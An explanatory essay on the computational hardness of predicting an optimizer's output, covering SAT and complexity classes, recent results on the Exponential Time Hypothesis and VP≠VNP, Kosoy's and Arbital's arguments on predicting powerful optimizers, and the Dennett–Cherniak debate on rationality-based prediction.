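# The computational hardness of predicting where an optimizer ends up

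## Optimizers, predictors and what makes a problem hard

An optimizer is a process that takes a problem and returns an option because that option scores well on a goal. Route planners and chess programs are optimizers, and economists often model firms and shoppers the same way. People often forecast what such systems will do from their goals. For example, they expect that a driver who wants to get home will probably take the fastest road. This is goal-based prediction, which means forecasting an agent's outcome from its goal and situation without running or copying its reasoning. An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do, because working out the best action can be as hard for the observer as for the agent. How often that happens, and how much computation the observer needs, are largely questions for computational complexity theory, the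 branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

A satisfiability (SAT) solver receives a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and looks for values that make the whole formula true. A chess engine receives a position and returns a move, with the aim of winning. An observer can know either goal completely, since the formula fully specifies the solver's goal and the rules of chess define checkmate. The observer must then predict which values the solver will return or which move the engine will play. Knowing that a strong engine plays to win is good evidence that it will beat a beginner, but much weaker evidence about whether it will move the knight or the rook.

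An observer with a copy of the program can always use replay, which means running the agent's own algorithm step by step. Replay takes about as much computation as the agent used. A shortcut is a method that predicts the outcome with much less computation, and the debate over predicting optimizers is mostly about when shortcuts exist.

### A formula small enough to solve by hand

Consider the formula

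(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z)

Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is true when every clause is true. It is one instance of SAT, an instance being a single concrete problem that an optimizer receives. With 1 for true and 0 for false, three variables allow eight assignments. The goal test is the procedure that checks whether a candidate meets the goal. Here it means going through the clauses one at a time: x=1, y=0, z=1 fails at the second clause. A solution is an assignment that passes, and there are two of them:

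- x=0, y=1, z=1
- x=1, y=1, z=1

If y were 0, the first clause would require x=1 and the second would require x=0. So y must be 1. The third clause then forces z=1, and x can be either 0 or 1.

The backbone of a formula is the set of variables that take the same value in every solution, here y and z. An observer who finds the backbone can predict those values for any correct solver, however it works. The value of x depends on the solver. A program that tries 0 first will set x=0, which forces y=1 through the first clause, then set z=1 and stop. A program that tries 1 first will reach the other solution. The observer therefore can't predict x from the goal alone, but can if they know which value the program tries first.

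An observer can fail to predict where an optimizer ends up for two reasons. The goal may leave part of the outcome open, or it may determine the outcome completely but the answer would take too much computation to work out. Complexity theory studies the second problem.

### Easy problems, hard problems and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size n never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as $n^3$. Theorists treat polynomial time as the rough boundary of what is practical. At n = 100, $n^3$ is a million steps. Trying every true/false assignment of 100 variables takes $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Cleverer methods are faster, but still too slow to be practical. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer for formulas with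 at most three variables per clause, whose running time grows as the golden ratio, about 1.618, to the power n. For 100 variables, that is roughly 25,000 years at the same speed, before counting a further factor for the length of the formula.

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Strictly, it contains only decision problems, which ask a yes-or-no question such as whether a solution exists. A search problem asks for the solution itself. Cook notes that 2-SAT, the version of SAT with at most two variables per clause, is in P. The formula above is a 2-SAT formula, so a fast solver exists for it and every larger formula of the same kind.

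NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find them. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group is quick, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

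Theorists compare problems by reduction, a fast translation that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. The small formula shows how SAT turns into the friendship problem. Each entry in each clause becomes a person, which gives six people: x and y from the first clause, not-x and y from the second, and not-y and z from the third. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other. A group of three mutual friends then contains one entry from every clause, and making those entries true solves the formula. For example, the group x, y, z gives the solution x=1, y=1, z=1. The person not-y belongs to no such group because y is part of the backbone and equals 1 in every solution. Anyone who could find large groups of friends quickly could therefore solve formulas quickly.

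A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. 3-SAT, which allows three variables per clause, is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Fortnow puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. Because these problems all reduce to one another, a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

Describing how hard chess is requires a larger class. Suppose two players assign values in the small formula, one trying to make it true and the other, the spoiler, trying to make it false. If the spoiler controls only x, the other player sets y=1 and z=1 and wins. If the spoiler controls y, the spoiler sets it to 0 and the formula fails. Deciding who wins such games on formulas of any size, with the players alternating many times, is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with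 polynomial memory. Theorists believe this class is harder than NP. Chess on an n-by-n board is also PSPACE-complete if a rule ends every game within a polynomial number of moves, and it is even harder without that rule.

An observer who guesses a SAT solver's output can run the goal test to check quickly whether the guess is a possible answer. No comparable check is known for a guessed chess move, because confirming that it wins by force requires an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. Real engines, however, do not play perfect chess. They search until their time runs out and play the best move found so far, so replaying the search takes only as much computation as the engine used. The hardness of perfect play does not by itself show that an engine's actual move is hard to predict.

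All these classes also describe how difficulty grows with size, not how hard a single formula or 8-by-8 board is. They are worst-case notions. Assuming P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, though most instances may be easy. Average-case difficulty means difficulty on instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as formulas with randomly chosen clauses. Fortnow notes that even if P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, SAT solvers and neural networks could handle the problems people care about.

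### Where the hardness assumptions stand

Most claims that a problem is hard rest on unproved assumptions. The largest is that P ≠ NP, which nobody had publicly proved or refuted as of early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, report that most computer scientists believe it. Specialists disagree far more about how close a proof is. Fortnow, writing on 3 December, does not expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", because he thinks a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and no good line of attack exists. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had come to feel a proof "is not far". Both theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and for the prediction question, whether it is true matters more than when it is proved.

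A stronger assumption has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ on n variables. In October 2026 AI systems at two companies found algorithms that beat this. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents one that a Claude research model found on 16 October without human input. The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, however small. OpenAI's algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), works for any fixed number of variables per clause and also counts the solutions. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes time

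$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$

Both results have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Human mathematicians soon simplified the argument, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) refers to an 18-page self-contained version by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

The new bound's advantage over exhaustive search grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97n, against n for trying every assignment, and it does not fall to half of n until there are $2^{256}$ variables. The true constants are worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the OpenAI paper's parameters to compute the input size at which the method stops being plain exhaustive search. The threshold is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables for the algorithm in the main text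 and $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses for the refined version that attains the stated bound. The observable universe has around $2^{266}$ atoms, so no computer will ever hold a formula on which the method improves on exhaustive search. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which makes guesses, follows their consequences and records a new clause whenever it hits a contradiction. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat clause learning.

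The result removes the premise of any argument that predicting a SAT solver must take $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. It does not affect arguments that prediction must take more than polynomial time, because the new running time still exceeds every polynomial. The result also does not carry over to all of NP. Fortnow notes that it gives no improvement for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a list of cities) or subset sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a target), where the best algorithms still take roughly $2^n$ and $2^{n/2}$ steps. Reductions from those problems to 3-SAT add so many variables that the saving disappears.

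In November 2026 the assumption that VP ≠ VNP became a theorem. This algebraic relative of P ≠ NP concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. There are fast algorithms for the determinant, but computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s that no polynomial-size algebraic circuit, meaning a computation built only from additions and multiplications, can compute the permanent. Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs on 23 November. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n table needs circuits of size at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$, which is more than any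 polynomial but far below the size of the best known method, about $2^n$.

The VP ≠ VNP result does not settle P versus NP, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary computers, which can inspect and manipulate individual bits, so a task that is too hard for the circuits may still be feasible for a computer. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his confidence in P ≠ NP changed only slightly, from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and then to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

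### What training adds

A human observer who cannot predict a solver's output can wait for it to finish, but a neural network trained as a predictor has to answer from the input, within the computation its designers allow. Suppose developers record the assignment a solver returned for each of a million formulas, then train a network to produce the assignment from the formula. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors. The error depends only on the answer, so the network can use any internal method that produces right answers.

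On a given kind of instance, the network may do three things. It may use a shortcut, such as recognising that the pair (x or y) and (not x or y) always forces y=1. It may search, trying values and following their consequences much as the solver does. Or it may fail and return an assignment that looks typical but breaks a clause. It may also do a mixture of these. For example, it could get the backbone right while guessing at x.

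A trained network is an algorithm, so hardness assumptions limit what it can do. Fortnow observes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible set of weights fails on a problem like the friendship one. Ruling out a separate network for each input size requires a somewhat stronger assumption, that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits, which theorists also widely believe. If that assumption holds, no network of moderate size can solve every large 3-SAT formula that has a solution, though one may still solve nearly every formula it is given in practice.

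Two networks that predict an agent's behavior with the same error rate could differ in whether they contain an optimizer. A network contains one if it predicts the agent by doing the agent's search itself, but it doesn't need one if it relies on a shortcut.

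## The view that predicting the outcome costs as much as reaching it

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks that shortcuts are rare when the agent is a powerful optimizer. On her account, an optimization algorithm turns computational resources, such as processor time, into utility, which is a score for how well an outcome meets the goal. The utility it reaches depends on how much computation it uses and how much it achieves with each unit, which she calls optimization power per unit of resources. Suppose an observer's prediction is close enough to the agent's real output to have similar utility. Then the process behind the prediction must have reached about the same product of power and resources. That leaves the observer three options:

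- run a similar algorithm with similar resources
- run a dumber algorithm with more resources
- run a smarter algorithm with fewer resources

An observer who predicts the outcome with a similar or smarter algorithm is also running a powerful optimizer, and a dumber algorithm will usually take too much computation. For example, a program might spend an hour planning a delivery round and find a route 300 km shorter than the obvious one. An observer who can write down an equally short route before the program finishes must also be good at planning routes.

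Kosoy exempts easy problems, which a simple algorithm can solve with little computation or a person can work out unaided. She also accepts that observers can predict some properties of what an agent will do, and she hopes that advanced AI will eventually have provable safety guarantees. Her claim covers predictions good enough to use in place of the agent's answer. A prediction can closely resemble the answer and still not be good enough to replace it. For the three-variable formula in the last section, x=1, y=1, z=0 matches a solution on two variables but fails the third clause.

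Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, applies a version of the argument to Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. So a programmer who wants a superhuman chess program has to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* allows an exception for very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, presumably including noughts and crosses.

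The claim depends on the prediction being exact. An observer who gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a 5% chance has a well-calibrated forecast, but it doesn't help them play chess. Arbital describes a second player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random from the observer's forecast. The observer has the same forecast for both players' next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue makes the observer more pessimistic about winning, because the program has probably found something good, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably just bad.

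Kosoy says she does not yet know the right formalism for her argument, and the product rule needs one. If optimization power per unit of resources just means utility gained per unit, the rule is true by definition, even for an observer who guessed the answer by luck or copied it from an earlier run. The rule limits observers only if efficient algorithms are scarce or take a lot of computation to find.

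### Measuring how much work a goal takes

Kosoy has also proposed a measure of how goal-directed an agent is, which depends partly on how much harder a goal is to achieve than to evaluate. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. Every policy is the best one for some utility function and some beliefs about the environment, because a utility function can simply reward whatever the policy does. Being optimal in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish goal-directed policies from others.

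Kosoy avoids this by charging for complexity. Her cost C of a program is a weighted sum of five terms: its length, the memory it uses, the logarithm of its running time, and the memory and the logarithm of the time spent on computation beforehand, such as training. The logarithms put searching and remembering on the same scale. Trying every string of n bits takes about $2^n$ steps, which adds n to the cost, and storing the right string adds n bits to the program. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

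$C(\pi') \ge D(\zeta) + C(U) + g$

Here D(ζ) is a penalty for how far the beliefs depart from a simple default. A utility function that only rewards copying the policy is about as complex as the policy, so it gives a g of about zero. A SAT solver can have a much higher g because its utility function only has to check clauses.

Anyone who could predict the agent's action in every situation could act on those predictions and do equally well, so the predictor is one of the policies π′ in the definition. Its cost must therefore be at least g more than that of the goal and beliefs. This makes Kosoy's intuition precise, but it does not show that any particular agent has a high g. Showing that would require ruling out every lower-cost policy that does as well, and Kosoy lists the difficulty of computing g as an open problem. The measure is also too coarse to detect many shortcuts. With base-2 logarithms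 and a price of 1, a predictor a thousand times faster than the agent has a cost only about 10 units lower.

### The argument as a proof about NP search problems

For agents that solve NP search problems, the argument can be made rigorous:

1. The agent receives an instance, such as a formula, and returns an output that passes the goal test.
2. An observer receives the same instance and predicts the output exactly.
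3. The prediction is identical to the output, so it passes the goal test too.
4. The prediction is therefore a solution, and the observer's method solves every instance on which it correctly predicts a successful agent.
5. The method cannot be faster on those instances than the fastest solver for them.
6. If the agent solves every solvable instance of an NP-hard problem, and P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time method predicts all its outputs.

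Only step 6 uses an unproved assumption. Predicting the program's exact output also solves the formula, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, x=1, y=1, z=1 satisfies the small formula, but a program that tries 0 first outputs a different solution. Exact prediction is therefore at least as hard as solving the formula and can be harder.

Prediction is hard even though checking a prediction is easy, because you first need a prediction to check, and a random guess is unlikely to be right. If a formula with 100 variables has only one solution, a random assignment satisfies it with probability $1/2^{100}$.

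Checking does help an observer who has already narrowed the options. Given a list of 1,000 assignments that includes a solution, the observer can find it in at most 1,000 checks. This strengthens the argument, because a fast way to produce such lists would also be a fast way to solve formulas. Similarly, if an unreliable predictor correctly predicts the agent's output once in every thousand independent attempts on the same formula, an observer who checks each prediction will find a solution after about a thousand attempts on average. So for NP search problems, even a small chance of predicting the whole output is useful, provided the predictor has that chance on every instance. Repeated attempts don't help if the predictor always succeeds on one formula in a thousand and always fails on the rest, and the formulas it succeeds on may just be the easy ones.

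### When nobody can recognise the right answer

Measuring a tour of 20 cities takes only 20 distances and some addition. That is enough to tell whether the tour meets a goal of being under 1,000 km, but not whether it is the shortest tour, because there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible tours (counting each route and its reverse as one) and any of the others might be shorter.

*Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) studies how to train models that output structured objects such as routes. It proves that, for a model that scores possible routes, deciding whether any route scores higher than a given one is NP-complete. Showing a better route proves a "yes", but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove a "no" in general. The paper also shows that training on a particular set of observations can produce this hard case, without a specially invented scoring rule.

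The step-by-step argument still works for shortest tours, since an exact prediction of a shortest tour is itself a shortest tour. However, the observer can no longer confirm the prediction. Given a list of 1,000 tours, they can pick out the shortest on the list, but they can't tell whether a shorter one is missing from it.

In chess, the difficulty is checking a move, since the candidates are easy to list. A typical position has a few dozen legal moves, and even on an n-by-n board the number grows only polynomially, so a random guess will match the engine's move fairly often. But no quick way is known to check that a move is best, so repeating an unreliable prediction and checking each answer does not work. Watching the game shows whether the observer predicted the engine's move, but not whether that move was best.

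### The agent's budget

The argument is weakest at step 5, which compares the predictor with the fastest solver, whereas the view under discussion compares the predictor with the agent. A real agent stops after some number of steps, T. An observer who knows the agent's program and input can replay the run and reach the same output in about T steps, whether or not the agent succeeds.

A reader of Arbital objected that a person could in principle predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations on paper. The reader agreed that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and concluded that such programs are unpredictable only when time is limited. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a minute would need roughly 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. A modern computer could do the same work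 quickly, and people couldn't predict the moves because they compute too slowly.

Aaronson had made a more general version of the point in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), while discussing whether computational limits could protect free will from prediction. Such limits might stop Bob from predicting himself, but they cannot stop Alice from predicting Bob if she has a bit more computing power than he does.

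NP-hardness does not make predicting an agent harder than running it. It is a property of whole families of instances, and for any single formula there is a short program that just prints the answer. Even over a whole family, a predictor can replay the agent, so the time needed for prediction depends on the agent's own running time. If the agent always stops within polynomial time, replay also takes polynomial time, which complexity theorists count as easy. If P ≠ NP, such an agent will fail on some instances of an NP-hard problem, and replay predicts those failures too. Under the same assumption, an agent that never fails must sometimes run for longer than polynomial time, but replaying it takes no longer than running it did.

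Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian describe the underlying distinction in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. Let V(f, **E**) be the value an agent achieves in a set of environments **E** if its behaviour is f. A perfectly rational agent has the behaviour that maximizes V over all possible behaviours, with no regard to how long the calculation takes. A bounded-optimal agent has the best behaviour that any program can produce on a given machine M:

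$\arg\max_{f \in \mathrm{Feasible}(M)} V(f, \mathbf{E})$

Hardness results for optimal tours or perfect chess concern perfectly rational agents. An observer who assumes perfect rationality may face an impossible calculation and still mispredict what the actual program does. Bounded optimality, which assumes the agent runs the best program for its machine, describes real agents better, but an observer can replay the agent's computation only if they have that program. An observer who knows only the goal and the machine would have to search for the best program, which may take far more computation than running it.

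Observers who don't have the program can sometimes learn to predict its behavior from past outputs. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg studies programs that predict the next item in a sequence, and finds that the sequences that are hard to predict are those that take an extreme amount of computation to generate. If the generating process has limited computing time and the predictor has no limit, a simple predictor eventually learns any such sequence. It can do this by running every possible program within the time limit and discarding those whose output doesn't match the sequence so far. The number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of program length, so this method is infeasible in practice. Legg notes that the difficult case is when both the process and the predictor have limited computing time.

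What the step-by-step argument does establish is a bound on the size of a shortcut. Write $T_{\text{best}}$ for the time the fastest solver needs. Since the predictor cannot beat that solver,

$T_{\text{agent}} / T_{\text{predictor}} \le T_{\text{agent}} / T_{\text{best}}$

An observer can save at most as much computation as the agent wastes. Suppose an agent tries all assignments of a 100-variable formula in numerical order and returns the first that works. At a billion steps a second, this could take 40 trillion years. An observer can instead use the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm from the last section to check whether a solution exists with the first variable set to 0. If one does, the observer fixes that variable at 0, otherwise at 1, and then repeats the check for each remaining variable. If processing the formula counts as one step each time, the hundred checks take around 40,000 years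 at the same speed. The observer predicts the agent's exact output about a billion times faster than by rerunning the agent, which is an example of Kosoy's smarter algorithm with fewer resources.

If the agent already uses the fastest possible algorithm, no such saving exists. The bound is therefore tightest for very efficient optimizers, which are the ones Kosoy has in mind. But nobody knows how close most agents are to the limit, because nobody knows $T_{\text{best}}$ for most problems. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered the theoretical limit for 3-SAT, but didn't make it faster to solve in practice. Even for some easy problems, algorithms have only recently reached the limit. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm in November 2026 for minimum spanning trees, which connect every point in a network using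 links with the lowest total weight. The previous record for algorithms that don't use randomness was very slightly slower than linear and had stood for decades.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations have no large shortcut, whatever the answer to P versus NP. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the first version in 1965, and Stearns and F. C. Hennie improved it a year later. If s(n) and t(n) are ordinary running times and t(n) grows faster than s(n) log s(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within t(n) steps, but no program can solve it within s(n) steps. For instance, some problems can be solved in $n^3$ steps but not in $n^2$.

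The proof constructs a program, D, that disagrees with every faster program on at least one input. D takes another program's code as input, runs that program on the same code, and stops after about t(n) steps. If the other program has answered by then, D gives the opposite answer. Suppose that a fast program F always gave the same answers as D. Given F's code, padded with useless lines if necessary, D would have time to run F to the end and would then give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. The factor of log s(n) covers the overhead of running one program inside another.

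Therefore, no method can predict every T-step program in much less than T steps, since it would fail on D. The theorem ignores constant factors, so it is compatible with a method that is a thousand times faster on every input. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* notes that the theorem only rules out simulating $n^2$-step programs in significantly fewer than $n^2$ steps. It puts a lower bound on Alice's running time but does not stop her from predicting Bob.

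The theorem also does not show which useful programs resemble D. A program that counts to a billion and then prints 7 takes over a billion steps, but anyone who reads the code can predict the result at once. Critics of Kosoy's view think many optimizers can similarly be predicted without running them in full. To rule this out for a particular optimizer, a theorist would need something like a reduction, proving that any fast way to predict the optimizer would also give a fast way to predict D.

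Such reductions exist for a few natural problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that deciding who wins at chess on an n-by-n board, with no limit on the length of games, is among the hardest problems that programs can solve in exponential time. By the hierarchy theorem, no polynomial-time program can decide the winner. Nobody has a comparable proof for SAT or shortest tours. The chess result also concerns perfect play, not the moves of an engine that stops after T steps.

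## The view that a goal often gives a cheap prediction

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways for a chess player to predict a computer's moves. From the physical stance, the player traces electrical signals through the circuits until the machine prints a move. From the design stance, the player ignores the electronics and replays the program by following its instructions. Both would work in principle, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player treats the computer as a rational agent, works out the best move given its goals and information, and predicts that it will play that move.

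### What the chess argument claims

A prediction from the intentional stance assumes that the computer works as designed and that the design is optimal. Dennett calls such predictions "very precarious". They can fail because the observer is wrong about the computer's goals or information, several moves are equally good, or the program has a flaw. They can also fail because the observer is worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is close to Kosoy's point. Dennett claims that they still come true often enough to be useful when no other method is practical.

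In 1971 strong players could beat any chess program, so the main risk in predicting a program's move was that it would overlook the best one. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which Dennett discussed ten years later in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review), predictions were more likely to go wrong because the observer failed to find the best move.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, is more specific about how much the method can predict. Sometimes a move is forced, meaning that one option is clearly the least bad, and the observer can predict it. In a typical position, perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so the observer can rule out the rest without knowing which of the six the opponent will choose.

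Suppose an engine has 36 legal moves in a position. If all are equally likely, it takes about 5.2 bits to specify the one played, since $\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$. If assuming that the engine is rational leaves six equally likely moves, it takes 2.6 bits, so the assumption has removed half of the uncertainty. That helps a lot in predicting one move, but not a whole game. If the engine makes 40 moves and has six plausible options each time, about $10^{31}$ sequences remain.

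None of this conflicts with Kosoy's argument, since someone who picks at random from the six plausible moves will still lose to Deep Blue.

Dennett accepts that an observer using the intentional stance can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use in a speech. But the observer can confidently predict that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions. Dennett considers this neutrality about detail a strength, because the observer can chain such predictions together without knowing how each step will happen.

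He illustrates this with a contest between a human and a Martian who predicts everything from physics. Both hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, repeat that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and ask the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every movement on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house.

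The human's prediction takes extremely little computation, but the example is easy. The caller has already made a plan and announced it, so the human doesn't have to work it out. Buying wine and driving home are also the kind of easy problem that Kosoy exempts. The contest shows how much physical detail an observer can ignore, but it gives little evidence about how hard it is to predict the result of a difficult search.

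### Cherniak's objection

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, agrees that people predict each other well from beliefs and desires. In one of his examples, from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that an opponent will run to save a hidden photograph. The plan works, and the opponent's reaction is easy to predict once the situation is clear. But Cherniak objects to the assumption of ideal rationality that philosophers often use to explain such successes.

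An ideally rational agent takes every action that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. It must therefore draw every inference needed to recognise those actions, however long the reasoning takes, which no finite agent can do. Cherniak calls this limit on time and mental capacity the finitary predicament, and he notes that even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would be in it.

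Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In 1981 many mathematicians accepted the axioms of number theory and wanted to know whether the conjecture followed from them, but nobody had worked it out. Suppose that one of these mathematicians had to give the right answer to survive. An observer who assumed ideal rationality would predict a correct answer, but could not say whether it was yes or no, because working that out would take too much computation. The assumption would also be false of the mathematician, who might get the answer wrong.

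Economists sometimes compare ideal rationality to the ideal gas laws, which are slightly wrong about real gases but close enough to use. Cherniak thinks a better comparison in many situations is phlogiston, the substance early chemists wrongly believed burning things give off. He argues that an agent may do no better than chance at choosing the best action when finding it is as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture.

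Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) calculates how long it would take to check a simpler requirement, that an agent's beliefs never contradict one another. The agent could use a truth table, which has one line for each way of assigning true or false to its beliefs. For 138 independent propositions, the table has $2^{138}$ lines, or about $3 \times 10^{41}$. A computer that had been running since the Big Bang, checking each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, would still not have finished.

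This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because a truth table is exhaustive search. If the beliefs formed a formula with at most three variables per clause, the Monien–Speckenmeyer algorithm would need around $7 \times 10^{28}$ steps, which would take about three days at the same speed, not counting the factor for the formula's length. Cherniak's other point holds for any algorithm. Standard models of rationality require an agent to determine whether any given sentence of first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there exists", follows from its premises. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this, so no computer, however fast, could be such an agent.

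Predictions that seem to use this unrealistic assumption still work. Cherniak suggests that theorists overlook the agent's failures because they can't identify the best action either. In practice they predict whatever follows from fairly easy reasoning, which is also roughly what the agent does, so their predictions work when the observer and the agent find the same things easy. This approach works much less well for a person predicting a chess engine, which may find a 15-move combination that the person never considered.

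Cherniak's alternative is minimal rationality, which requires that an agent attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that make sense given its beliefs and desires, and not too many that don't. This condition alone predicts little, so Cherniak adds a theory of which inferences the agent finds feasible and another of how its memory works. For example, a trumpet player may know that practising angers the landlord. If the player thinks of this while practising, they will almost certainly conclude that the landlord will be angry, but otherwise they may miss it. The observer therefore needs to know something about the agent's psychology as well as its goals. People can often use their own minds as a guide to other people's, but they would have to learn an unfamiliar machine's psychology separately.

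A limited agent may also aim for less than the best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses Cherniak's proposal alongside the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough. If many options are good enough, the agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers them, as the value of x did in the three-variable formula. A satisficer's search can take much less computation than a maximizer's, but its goal can be less useful for predicting the result.

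### Replies open to Dennett

Dennett can reply that most predictions need very little reasoning. *True Believers* recommends starting from perfect rationality and revising downward as the agent makes mistakes. The observer has to list only the implications of the agent's beliefs that matter for what it does next. This answers the complaint that a person has infinitely many beliefs to track, but not the Goldbach example, where a single relevant inference is too hard. Dennett says that limited powers of inference raise "particularly knotty problems", sets them aside and refers readers to Cherniak.

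Dennett had already granted in 1971 that no actual system is perfectly rational, but he opposed building a fixed amount of error into the theory. If a group of chess players make three illegal moves per game on average without noticing, he argues, they are still playing chess badly, not playing a different game whose rules allow three illegal moves. Anyone who wants to predict their mistakes should stop assuming rationality and study how they behave, from the design or physical stance.

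Cherniak responds that the lower standard need not be arbitrary, because the psychology of the particular agent determines it. The two positions are similar where prediction is concerned, since both hold that predicting an agent's errors requires facts about how it reasons. Cherniak includes these facts in the theory of belief, while Dennett treats using them as a change of stance. The practical question is how much an observer can predict without them.

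Cherniak leaves open whether there is any particular inference that all believers must be able to make, while Evnine's *The Universality of Logic* argues that all rational agents share some logical abilities. If so, an observer could rely on those abilities even in an unfamiliar agent. That would help the observer predict obvious inferences, but probably not the long calculations behind a strong chess move.

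Another reply is that science uses false assumptions all the time. *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (Hooker, 1994) applies to Cherniak's arguments a theory of scientific idealisation that separates purely quantitative, reversible simplifications from irreversible ones. Ignoring air resistance when a stone falls a short distance is reversible, since a physicist can add the resistance back and get a slightly different answer. Ignoring a chess engine's time limit may not be, since an engine that stops a second earlier can choose a different move, and an observer can't work out that move from the perfect one alone.

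### Analysing a program without running it

An exchange under Kosoy's comment concerns whether predicting a program requires running it. Kosoy had suggested that it almost does by definition, because any algorithm that accurately predicts an agent can itself count as an instance of that agent. An objector called this "manifestly false", arguing that a person can tell, without getting stuck in a loop, that some programs will loop forever, and can work out what a recursive Fibonacci program will return without executing it. The objector added that an analyst might learn more about an agent this way than the agent could ever know about itself.

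In the Fibonacci sequence each number is the sum of the previous two, starting from F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1. A naive recursive program finds F(50) by calling itself to find F(49) and F(48), and so on down to F(0) and F(1). Because it never stores a result, it computes F(48) twice, F(47) three times and F(46) five times, and the repetition keeps growing. In total it makes 40,730,022,147 calls.

An observer who knows some algebra can use two identities instead:

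$F(2k) = F(k)\,[\,2F(k+1) - F(k)\,]$

$F(2k+1) = F(k)^2 + F(k+1)^2$

Each round starts with two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers and produces a pair about twice as far along the sequence. Six rounds take the position from 0 to 1, 3, 6, 12, 25 and finally 50. In the fifth round, for example, F(12) = 144 and F(13) = 233 give F(25) = 144² + 233² = 75,025. The last round gives F(50) = 75,025 × 167,761 = 12,586,269,025. The program returns the same number, but it makes tens of billions of calls, while this method takes a few dozen arithmetic operations.

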